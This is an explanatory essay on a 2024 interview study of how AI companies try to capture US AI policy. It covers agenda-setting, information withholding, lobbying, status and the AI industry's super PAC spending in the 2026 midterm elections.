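# Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) on regulatory capture in AI policy

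## What the study asked and how it was done

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Economists have written about it since the early 1970s, mostly in relation to older industries. In 2023, as governments began to consider laws for artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase appeared in legislative testimony, in newspapers and on Twitter, usually without an explanation of how capture would happen. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out to explain this. They asked AI policy experts which outcomes would count as capture in the United States, which companies were trying to influence policy, and through what channels. The study covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems with many uses, such as large language models.

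Wei was at Harvard Law School and was also a fellow at RAND, a nonprofit research organization whose Technology and Security Policy Center ran the project. Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande were at Harvard University. Wei and colleagues posted the paper in October 2024, and it appeared in the proceedings of that year's AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Researchers still cite it, most recently in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a paper on public comments to regulators.

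### What counts as capture

The classic account of regulatory capture is George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist, argued that industries often want regulation because they can use the power of the state to keep competitors out. For example, a license that takes two years and a team of lawyers to get only inconveniences an established firm but may put a new one out of business. In this model, capture leads to rules that are too strict, and customers pay higher prices as a result.

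Most people who talk about capture in AI policy mean Stigler's version, with licenses for AI developers as the standard example. In a 2023 post, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting this kind of capture. Wei and colleagues cite the post among several accusations from corporate figures that seem to serve the accuser's own interests. The accusation is easy to make, and a company that would prefer no rules has an obvious reason to make it.

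Later scholars widened the idea. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the field, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, defines capture as the process through which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". Daniel Carpenter, writing in 2013 about the US drug regulator, included industry pressure that leaves rules too weak, the opposite of the problem Stigler described. The wider definition matters a great deal for AI because it means a company that lobbies to kill a safety law can be engaged in capture. Stigler's model rules this out because the company wants less regulation. Most of the experts in the study worried about weak regulation or none.

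The choice of model also affects what one thinks lawmakers should do. *Law Proofing the Future* gives plausible reasons to expect capture in AI: the technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. It concludes that lawmakers who rush to regulate may expose the public to capture. But if capture includes under-regulation, holding back doesn't protect the public either, because the lack of a law may itself be a result of capture.

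Wei and colleagues count a policy outcome as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from influence that industry exerted on policymakers through some identifiable channel. They adapt this definition from Dal Bó, Carpenter and the economist Liam Wren-Lewis. Dal Bó's wording alone would count all successful lobbying as capture.

An invented example shows how the two parts work together. Suppose a proposed rule would require AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and the public would be better off with it.

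- Companies lobby against the rule and legislators drop it for that reason. There is influence and there is harm, so this is capture.
- Companies persuade legislators to replace a useless test in the draft with a better one. There is influence but no harm, so this is ordinary participation. Wei and colleagues regard some of it as desirable, since companies have technical knowledge that regulators need.
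- Legislators let the rule die because they are busy with other things, and no company had a hand in it. The public loses and the companies gain, yet this is a policy failure and not capture.
- Legislators pass the rule without any company having swayed them. Neither part of the definition holds.

In the difficult case between these, companies lobby hard against the rule and it fails, but it would have failed anyway. Influence and harm are both present, but the influence did not cause the harm. Distinguishing this case from capture requires knowing what legislators would have done without the lobbying, which is hard to learn from interviews or any other source.

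The harm condition is also hard to apply because someone has to decide what the public interest is, and Wei et al. decline to do so. Their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Two experts could therefore agree on every fact about a lobbying campaign but disagree about whether it resulted in capture.

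Wei and colleagues sort the places where harm might appear into three groups: policy content, enforcement, and the structure of governance. Policy content may include rules too weak to protect the public, rules that shut out new firms, product standards that favor particular companies, or a poor trade-off between, say, safety and justice. In enforcement, an agency may fail to apply a rule or may exempt certain firms from it. Problems in the structure of governance include an agency without the money to enforce anything, or a weak federal law that preempts (overrides) state laws.

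They also sort the channels of influence into 15 mechanisms in five groups. Four of the groups act on policymakers directly. In personal engagement, companies take part in formal policymaking, for example by lobbying. Incentive shaping uses rewards and penalties, and information capture affects what policymakers know. Cultural capture works through shared identity, personal relationships and the high status of industry figures. The fifth group, indirect capture, works through academics, the media, the public, or private bodies with regulatory functions, such as auditors.

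### The interviews

Little of this leaves a public record, and political influence is hard to measure in numbers, so the study relied on interviews. Wei conducted all 17 online in January and February 2024. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes and was semi-structured, meaning Wei had a fixed set of questions but could follow up on the answers. One was a group interview, so the number of people interviewed is somewhat higher than 17.

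Two interviewees came from government, one a current congressional staffer and the other a former one. Five were academics or researchers. Six interviews were with US civil society, mostly think tanks, and four were with European civil society, three in the EU and one in the UK. The study is about US policy and uses the European interviews as illustrations; there are too few of them to support findings about Europe. The descriptions of the interviewees mention no one from a regulatory agency, which is an odd gap in a study of regulatory capture, but a forgivable one because US agencies had no general-purpose AI rules to enforce at the time.

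Wei and colleagues found their interviewees through lists of AI policy experts, the staff of relevant institutions, Google searches and referrals from people they knew. They deliberately invited experts of varied backgrounds and ideologies, but they acknowledge that the sample is not random. A finding from 15 of the 17 interviews therefore can't be generalized to 88% of AI policy experts.

Wei et al. also did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. This avoided testimony from people who might want to defend their employer, but it also means that the study's findings about what companies want are mostly based on what outsiders believe. The outsiders disagreed on some points, such as why a firm would ever support regulation.

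Wei began each interview by asking about the goals of regulation, then asked what the industry actors taking part in policy wanted. These actors include AI developers and deployers, cloud and hardware companies, investors, trade associations and hired lobbyists. Wei then showed the interviewee a table of mechanisms, invited additions, and asked which were most relevant to AI policy, now or in the future. For each mechanism the interviewee picked, Wei asked for examples and for any safeguards against it.

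Some of the agreement among the experts may come from their having been shown a list, since it is easier to recognize a plausible item than to think of one. But they did not pick everything on it. Nobody picked private threats as a current mechanism, and only one interviewee brought up information overload, the flooding of officials with more material than they can assess.

The list also changed during the interviews, which is a more awkward problem. Wei and colleagues added examples, clarifications and whole mechanisms in response to earlier interviewees' questions and suggestions. This is good practice for building a framework, but it makes the counts hard to compare, because mechanisms added late had fewer chances to be chosen. Procedural obstruction, the deliberate stalling of official processes, may be an example. Wei and colleagues cite earlier scholarship for most mechanisms, but for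 this one they cite only a single interview, which is also the only one in which it came up. If the idea was added to the list because of that interview, we can learn very little from its count of one.

Wei transcribed the interview recordings with a private copy of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software, and removed identifying details. Where an interviewee refused to be recorded, the authors used Wei's notes. Wei and Ezell derived a set of codes, or labels, from their framework. Gabrieli and Deshpande independently applied the codes to the transcripts, and Wei and Ezell then refined the codes and settled disagreements by discussion.

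The authors describe agreement between the coders as very high but give no statistic for it, because they say the coding was fairly easy and disputes were few. That is probably true of a label like "donations and gifts". It is less obviously true of agenda-setting (steering which problems, goals, measures and solutions policymakers consider) and information management (selectively sharing, withholding or distorting information that policymakers need). A company that shows a senator its most flattering use cases could be doing either. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and information management in nine, and an agreement statistic for those two codes would have shown how much of the gap depends on how the coders separated them.

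Even if the interviews were coded perfectly, the counts would measure how often experts named a mechanism, not how strongly it affects policy. Thirteen interviews put advocacy among the most important mechanisms and four experts called donations and gifts currently important, but this does not show that advocacy influences policy more. Wei asked interviewees whether they had personally seen each mechanism at work, but the published totals do not separate those who had from those passing on what they had heard.

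Wei et al. defend the sample size by noting that other interview studies have reached saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes, with as few people or fewer. They add that AI regulation was young and that few people worked on it professionally. The second argument is fair, but the first shows only that 17 interviews can be enough. The study's own results give some reason to doubt that they were, since four of the 14 goals for regulation came up in just one interview each, and another expert might easily have named a new one. This is less of a concern for the mechanisms, because the list already covered most of what interviewees might have raised.

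### The literature review

Alongside the interviews, the authors reviewed existing research on capture in AI policy. Ezell and Wei searched four databases in October 2023 and again in early 2024 for texts that contained both an AI term, such as "AI governance", and a capture term, such as "regulatory capture" or "corporate capture". They found 255 articles. Ezell read the titles and abstracts and kept 120, dropping theses, articles only about influence by actors outside industry, and articles that named neither a mechanism nor a concrete outcome.

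The review is loose, and the authors present it that way. Many of the 120 articles devote only a few sentences to capture, as a warning attached to some other proposal, and Ezell often had to infer which mechanism the writer had in mind. The search would also have missed any article on AI lobbying that didn't use the word "capture". Still, the review shows what academics had focused on, which differed somewhat from what the experts focused on.

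| Mechanism | Articles (of 120) | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 27 | 15 |
| Information management | 29 | 9 |
| Advocacy | 25 | 13 |
| Academic capture | 17 | 10 |
| Status | 1 | 7 |
| Media capture | 0 | 7 |

Only one of the 120 articles discussed status, meaning the deference that policymakers show to admired executives and technical experts, but it came up in seven of the 17 interviews. People who work around Congress can watch this happen, but it leaves few traces in the documents scholars use. By contrast, the capture of private regulators, such as auditors and standards bodies, came up in 29 articles and fewer than seven interviews.

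The method explains some of the difference between the interviews and the literature. Interviewees had most of an hour and a list of mechanisms to hand, while a writer warning about capture in passing had to think of status unaided. The two sources are also not independent, because Wei and colleagues used the literature review to prepare their definitions and the examples they discussed in interviews. But a shared list cannot explain why interviewees picked status so much more often than writers did, and private regulators relatively less, so on that point the interviews add something the published work had missed.

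### Who funds RAND's work on AI

Wei and colleagues studied only companies, though they note that other special interests can also influence policy in their own ways. The groups they left out include philanthropic funders, who have paid for a good deal of RAND's work on AI.

The paper attributes its funding to "gifts from RAND supporters" but does not name them. In *How We're Funded*, RAND reports having more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors and describes its research as free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever the sponsor. One donor is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a program on risks from advanced AI. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for a technology policy training program and a research fund, and another $10.5 million in October 2023, three months before the interviews began. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*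 lists a $6 million gift to the center that ran the study, dated August 2024, after the interviews had ended but before the paper was published. None of these grant descriptions mentions the study, and the public record does not establish whose gift paid for it.

RAND's critics have emphasized its funding from Open Philanthropy. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, demanding details of RAND's part in drafting President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The letter is partisan, and much of it is about alleged censorship. It wrongly describes Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of AI companies. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. But the letter exaggerates a real connection. According to the Washington Examiner's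 *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Moskovitz was a major investor in the AI developer Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and in 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving that November.

None of this shows that a donor shaped the findings. A funder worried about advanced AI would presumably welcome a paper that warns of weak regulation, but it also cautions against concluding that companies have already captured US policy. The sample is harder to assess because all the interviewees are anonymous. One of the 17 interviews was with grantmakers at an unnamed technology-focused foundation, and readers cannot find out how many of the other interviewees worked for organizations that shared RAND's donors.

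## How companies shape what policymakers know and believe

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other mechanism, and one US think-tank expert told Wei that "the battle is being fought on the front of agenda-setting". Wei and colleagues cite *Two Faces of Power* (1962), in which political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people exercise power by keeping issues from coming up for decision, as well as by winning decisions. A company may therefore not need to win a policy debate if it has already persuaded legislators to ask a question that suits it.

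### How companies set the agenda

The most direct method is to argue against regulating general-purpose AI at all. Interviewees said that companies regularly tell policymakers to hold off so that the United States can win an "AI arms race" with China. They had also heard companies claim that policymakers must choose between safety and innovation, that AI developers are too important to interfere with, and that open-source models (which anyone may download and modify) drive economic growth. Two interviewees saw these arguments as extending a libertarian rhetoric about technology that dates back to the 1990s.

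The China argument is probably the most powerful of these because it makes a domestic question one of national security. A legislator who likes a testing rule on its merits may still drop it if keeping it seems to mean Chinese dominance. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and replies that AI's security problems call for stronger rules. The effect on US competitiveness depends on the rule. Delaying every new model by a year might end the United States' lead, while a duty to publish test results would occupy a few employees at a large developer. The argument that interviewees reported is not limited to rules that cause long delays, so companies can use it against any rule.

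Abeba Birhane and six co-authors found these themes again in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). Birhane said in a statement carried by TechCentral.ie that large AI companies frequently claim that regulation stifles innovation and red tape harms the national interest.

Companies can also steer attention toward some harms and uses and away from others. A UK think-tank expert described workshops and presentations where companies frame certain AI risks as the important ones. An AI ethics researcher complained that the focus on generated text and images leads people to ignore policing, surveillance and military uses. The researcher said that when someone raises those uses, developers deny any involvement in them.

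According to three interviewees, companies have also pushed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on general-purpose systems. A reasonable argument for this is that the same model can plan a menu or screen job applicants, and only screening applicants needs regulation. But regulating uses also moves legal duties from the developer to customers, such as hospitals or employers, that had no part in training the model and often cannot inspect it.

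Voluntary commitments influence policymakers more slowly. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to the abilities its models show in tests, and leading developers made a set of safety commitments at the White House. A think-tank executive said that announcements like these "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A legislative aide with a few weeks to draft a bill can write new requirements or copy those a company already follows. If the aide copies them, that company already complies with the bill, while its competitors may have to catch up. A former congressional staffer gave this as one reason large companies sometimes support regulation. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial, and by their definition a law modeled on a good company policy would not be capture.

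Companies also influence how policymakers measure success. The ethics researcher gave the example of demographic diversity in generated text and images, which companies treat as the "holy grail" of AI ethics but which the researcher called "not a sliver of the problems". Diversity in pictures is fairly easy to measure. A regulator who accepts it as the test of fairness may see progress while AI widens economic inequality.

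The former congressional staffer said that companies like to have their fights "in the technical weeds", where they know the most. The staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. The UK expert worried that such debates sideline civil society by turning a political question that affects many groups into a specialist one. But a bill that ignores the technical details may not work. For example, if a law covers only models above some amount of computing power, someone has to choose the amount. Wei and colleagues accept that technical discussion can improve regulation and that the more moderate rules it tends to produce are sometimes better.

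The count of 15 covers all these practices together. Most of the examples come from one to three interviewees, and the same ethics researcher supplied several of them. The experts broadly agreed that companies set the agenda, but there is much less evidence for any particular way they do it.

### Who gains from warnings about AI

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics have suggested several motives for companies to say this about their own product. A dangerous technology sounds like a powerful one, which may appeal to investors. If the danger lies in future models, today's models look harmless by comparison. The people who seem best qualified to judge the danger mostly work for the companies. The remedy might be a license that only large firms can afford, as in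 Stigler's model of capture.

Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies steer discussion toward convenient harms. In the published material, however, they did not single out extinction as one of those harms or claim that talk of extreme risk distracts from the harm AI does now. Wei and colleagues do cite a 2023 Atlantic article, "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy", but as literature on poor trade-offs between policy goals. One interviewee described the reverse, saying that executives who oppose regulation tell policymakers that the engineers who really understand AI are not afraid of it.

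The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) have since tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to DIZH, a digitalization program of Zurich's universities, to see how different portrayals of AI risk affect what people worry about. Participants remained highly concerned about present harms even after seeing dramatic warnings about the future.

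This is good evidence that the public can worry about two things at once, but it may not apply to legislators, whose committees can hold only so many hearings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also considers politicians and finds the claim of distraction largely unsupported. Its example is Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who acted on present-day AI problems while taking a critical view of proposals about future ones. One example is not conclusive, and the paper acknowledges that some distraction may still occur, but those who claim that it is large have not yet shown this.

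In another criticism, Deepak P. (2024) argues in *AI Safety* that governments and corporations dominate the discussion of AI safety, and that this discussion may give exploitative systems a "veneer of safety". On this view, people can be fully aware of present harms and still trust a product too much because its maker talks about safety.

### Safety work as a case against oversight

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, develop this criticism in the most detail. They examine how technologies that companies present as protecting people affect the law. Following the legal scholar Tim Wu, they distinguish avoidance, which reduces the burden of existing law, from change, which influences future law.

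Wei et al.'s clearest case of avoidance is a 2018 deal between Google and Mastercard. The companies matched encrypted records of online activity and shop purchases so that Google could learn whether an advertisement had led to a sale. Google said that the encryption kept each side from seeing personally identifiable information about the other's users. Privacy laws mostly apply to personal data, so if regulators accept this argument, a company can profit from combining people's records while the law treats those records as non-personal.

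Evaluations, the tests developers use to find out what a model can do, are the more relevant case for AI policy because here companies try to influence laws that are still being written. Yew and Judge describe a loop in which companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments to add safeguards if a model shows a dangerous ability. When legislators propose binding rules, companies point out that the science of testing is young. Governments and companies then fund more research on testing, which makes the voluntary system look more credible.

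In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". He was commenting on SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, contrasts the government's willingness to follow industry expertise in its voluntary testing agreements with how hard much of the industry fought SB 1047.

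But a narrative can serve a company and still be true. Yew and Judge say they are not arguing that these technologies fail to protect people. The science of AI testing was immature in 2024, and Amodei's point would have been just as sound coming from someone with no stake in the bill. A company can also consistently rely on a test internally and oppose writing it into law, since a test may be good enough to prompt caution but too crude to decide a fine. The immaturity of the tests is a good reason not to write particular ones into a statute, but a much weaker reason not to make companies report the results of whatever tests they run.

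Yew and Judge also have more evidence of what companies argued than of what those arguments achieved. In their best example of an apparent result, Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final law exempts open-source systems unless they fall into certain categories, such as high-risk uses. The order of events fits their account, but it does not show that Google's request produced the exemption or that the exemption harms the public, both of which regulatory capture would require.

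### Withholding information and flooding officials with it

Agenda-setting is easier when officials cannot check what companies tell them. Interviewees described information management mostly as companies withholding facts about AI systems or how they build them. A researcher at a European think tank gave the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI disclosed less about it than about earlier models, at a time when developers normally published certain data. In the technical report, OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety.

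Other interviewees complained that companies do not reveal what is in their training data, or that they say they have no information about how their data suppliers treat workers. A US think-tank leader raised the possibility of companies "stonewalling or slow-walking" official inquiries. The same interviewee said that companies share selected examples of responsible use to suggest that regulation is less necessary.

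Companies have other reasons for secrecy, including competition and copyright lawsuits. Most of these examples also involve declining to publish information, which is different from refusing to give it to a regulator who asks. But the effect on policy may be similar. If developers kept the size of their models secret, legislators who wanted a law to cover only the largest models would find it hard to set a threshold.

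Information overload is roughly the opposite problem. Only one interviewee raised it, noting that many companies had commented on a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Wei and colleagues call this a possible, limited example. It is a weak one, because NIST had asked for comments, and receiving many does not show that anyone meant to overwhelm its staff.

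Sarah Tran and three colleagues at the University of Washington have since studied such comments systematically. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, they collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal dockets about AI, mostly proposed rules and requests for information, and kept 2,664 for analysis. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, holding comment length constant. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, and most other organizations cited considerably more. One would expect business comments to cite the most if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material.

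| Commenter | All citations (business = 1) | Research articles (business = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters do, but found no reliable difference. Self-citation was concentrated in a few organizations of various types, with 38 commenters responsible for 55% of it.

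The study is a fair test of whether individual companies load their comments with citations, but a much weaker test of overload in general. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80% of them from individuals, and removed near-identical comments from mass campaigns. This was sensible because earlier research found that such comments contain little substance and rarely change a rule. But Wei and colleagues' example of overload is a comment drive organized by industry, whose comments these filters would largely remove. Holding length constant also hides the effect of length itself. A company that sent an agency 200 pages would give it much more to read, even if each page had few citations.

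The business category includes all kinds of companies, not only AI developers, but excludes the trade associations that represent them. Those associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so some of the industry's evidence may come through them instead.

Low citation counts are also compatible with information management, because a company that wants to keep its knowledge to itself would presumably supply less evidence. They don't show that companies are doing this, since a company could hand over valuable internal data without citing anything. Tran and colleagues also couldn't measure the effect of comments on regulators, because many of the dockets have not led to a rule. Their study did not cover what companies tell officials in private.

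### Status and personal ties

When officials cannot check a claim, they have to decide whom to believe, and cultural capture can influence that decision. Wei and colleagues take the idea from the legal scholar James Kwak, who described in 2013 how financial regulators came to identify with the bankers they supervised. No interviewee suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry in this way. The group identity interviewees had seen in the United States was mostly partisan. For example, lobbyists appealed to a shared party affiliation. Interviewees in Europe described lobbyists appealing to national interests to win more favorable rules for local AI companies.

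Relationship networks seemed more important. Professional lobbyists depend on them, and one interviewee thought a particular AI executive had more say in policy debates partly because the executive was "so extroverted and so personable" and knew many people.

Interviewees worried about the industry's social and intellectual status. A European interviewee said that elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO" and may echo the executive's views as a result. Companies also try to define who has intellectual status. According to an expert at a technical research organization, executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as old and out of date, and present "the builders" as the people who understand AI and therefore do not fear it.

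This argument is weak because some of the most prominent AI developers signed the extinction statement, and knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on how it will affect elections or wages. The ethics researcher added that some industry figures whom companies promote as experts may not understand the technology either.

But deference to industry is often reasonable, because many industry experts have knowledge that officials need. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave "genuinely helpful information" mixed with points that suited the company. Legislators can't easily separate the two, which makes the influence of status hard to resist. It is also hard to study, because an official who was right to trust an expert may vote the same way as one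 who was merely impressed.

### Remedies and their costs

Wei and colleagues describe their proposed remedies for these channels as preliminary. The most general is to build technical expertise in government, for instance by fully funding NIST, so that officials depend less on companies to explain the technology. This costs money, and many of the people with the right skills work in the industry. Rules that keep these people out of government would reduce one source of influence but leave officials less able to judge what companies tell them.

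Outsiders could also take part earlier. A European think-tank executive said the stage before anyone has drafted a proposal may be the most important, because the framing chosen then determines what the law looks like. US agencies usually invite comments after publishing a proposed rule, which is too late to influence that framing. A request for information can come earlier, but only organizations with staff to spare are likely to write a long reply. Wei and colleagues suggest programs to help consumers take part. They acknowledge that consultation slows policymaking, a serious drawback when AI changes so quickly, and call for research on ways to involve more people without much delay.

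Reporting and monitoring duties would address information management most directly, because officials could check what a company says against what it has to disclose. They would also help against agenda-setting, since a company finds it harder to steer attention away from a problem that appears in its own reports. But someone in government has to be able to understand the reports, so this remedy depends on the first. And if companies choose what the reports measure, officials may learn only what companies are happy to tell them.

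Many interviewees thought targeted measures against cultural capture were largely intractable. Wei and colleagues mention recruiting policymakers from more varied backgrounds, changing agency culture, and making officials aware of the problem so they can guard against it. Their table of remedies lists only "additional research needed" for all three kinds of cultural capture.

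## Lobbying, political money, hiring and funded institutions

Companies make many of their arguments to policymakers in person. Interviewees named advocacy, which covers lobbying and other direct contact with officials, among the most important mechanisms of industry influence in AI policy in 13 of the 17 interviews. Only agenda-setting came up more often.

### Lobbyists, dinners and trade associations

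The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed described private meetings, panels and "salon dinners". One of them, at a technical research organization, said that elected officials "kind of have to meet with" lobbyists because refusing would look like a snub. Officials who rarely refuse will mostly hear from whoever asks most often, which in AI policy is industry. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. Senior members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI that year with industry.

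Lobbying spending has since grown quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. These totals leave out Google, Microsoft and Meta.

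Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". This is an exaggeration, since some companies favor more oversight. But Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

A congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two European interviewees thought that an association's largest members may have the most control over its decisions. An expert at a technical research organization called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments tend to defer to it. An official who meets only the association may never learn that some of its members disagree.

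The experts saw little sign of rougher methods, such as private threats. The only example of procedural obstruction was a suggestion that companies might be deliberately delaying the work of AI standards bodies.

Most of the experts doubted that disclosure, the obvious remedy for advocacy, would be enough. An employee of an EU think tank thought that publishing lobbyists' meetings with policymakers would help slightly. A US think-tank executive had attended dinners "where gifting limits were stretched to their broadest definition", and disclosure might at least embarrass the people involved. Another US expert was more hopeful and pointed to two strictly enforced US laws, the Lobbying Disclosure Act and the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The doubts seem reasonable to the extent that a list of meetings shows who met whom but not what they said or whether it changed anything.

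### Money in elections

Later events have made the study's findings on donations out of date. In early 2024, only four experts called donations and gifts an important mechanism, and a fifth expected them to become one. One expert mentioned that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, announced in 2023 that it would support like-minded candidates and oppose those who "aim to kill America's advanced technological future". The expert said many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

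By September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups ahead of that year's midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Dark money groups spend on elections without disclosing their donors.

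Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single set of national rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. The network said in April 2026 that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

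Its main rival, Public First, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind it (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). By the end of June, the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go toward elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the super PAC network $1 million. The stipulation probably matters less than it seems to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for other expenses and spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

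Anthropic's money is industry influence too. If it helped pass rules that shut out smaller firms and harmed the public, that would be the kind of capture Stigler described.

The Arizona Capitol Times (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that super PACs with funding from Meta were prepared to spend $65 million on state-level candidates who favor the industry.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that Stan cites. The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give Leading the Future an obvious ally. The group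 may have gained more by showing other state legislators that writing an AI law can lead to an $8 million campaign against them.

Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to a CNBC report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Fortune (2026), however, concluded in June that AI companies were getting very little in return for their spending across 35 elections. Both can be true, because a super PAC can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, says that AI and cryptocurrency groups do this both to improve their record and to buy or reward loyalty. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

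In November Democrats won control of Congress. The industry spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other competitive general election race, but didn't get the result it wanted. Stan puts the spending there at $4.8 million and White at nearly $4.1 million. The table uses Stan's figures for New York and South Carolina and White's for the rest.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
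| New York 12th District (primary) | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
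| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
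| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won in November |

A good year for Democrats explains much of the pattern in these results, since most Republicans in the closest races lost whichever AI camp had backed them. The results therefore do not by themselves show that voters punished candidates for taking the industry's side. Even the Center for AI Safety, which might be expected to claim a victory for regulation, published a newsletter, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, that calls AI's effect on the congressional results unclear (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In a poll it cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centers had at least a major influence on their choice, but more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

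There is better evidence that candidates came to see industry money as a weakness in their opponents. In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counts 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding the industry to account. One advertisement attacked Buckhout for being supported by an AI super PAC. Campaigns usually test such messages before paying to broadcast them, so they presumably expected this one to work, though that does not show it changed many votes. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

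Donations may still influence policy when they fail to win elections. AI companies and executives also give directly to candidates. Citation Needed, the newsletter that runs the tracker, lists $108,887 for the Republican House Speaker, Mike Johnson, and $104,300 for the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Both held safe seats, so the donors were more likely seeking access or goodwill than trying to change the result. Wei and colleagues also count less tangible gifts, such as speaking engagements, which can fall below the thresholds in ethics rules.

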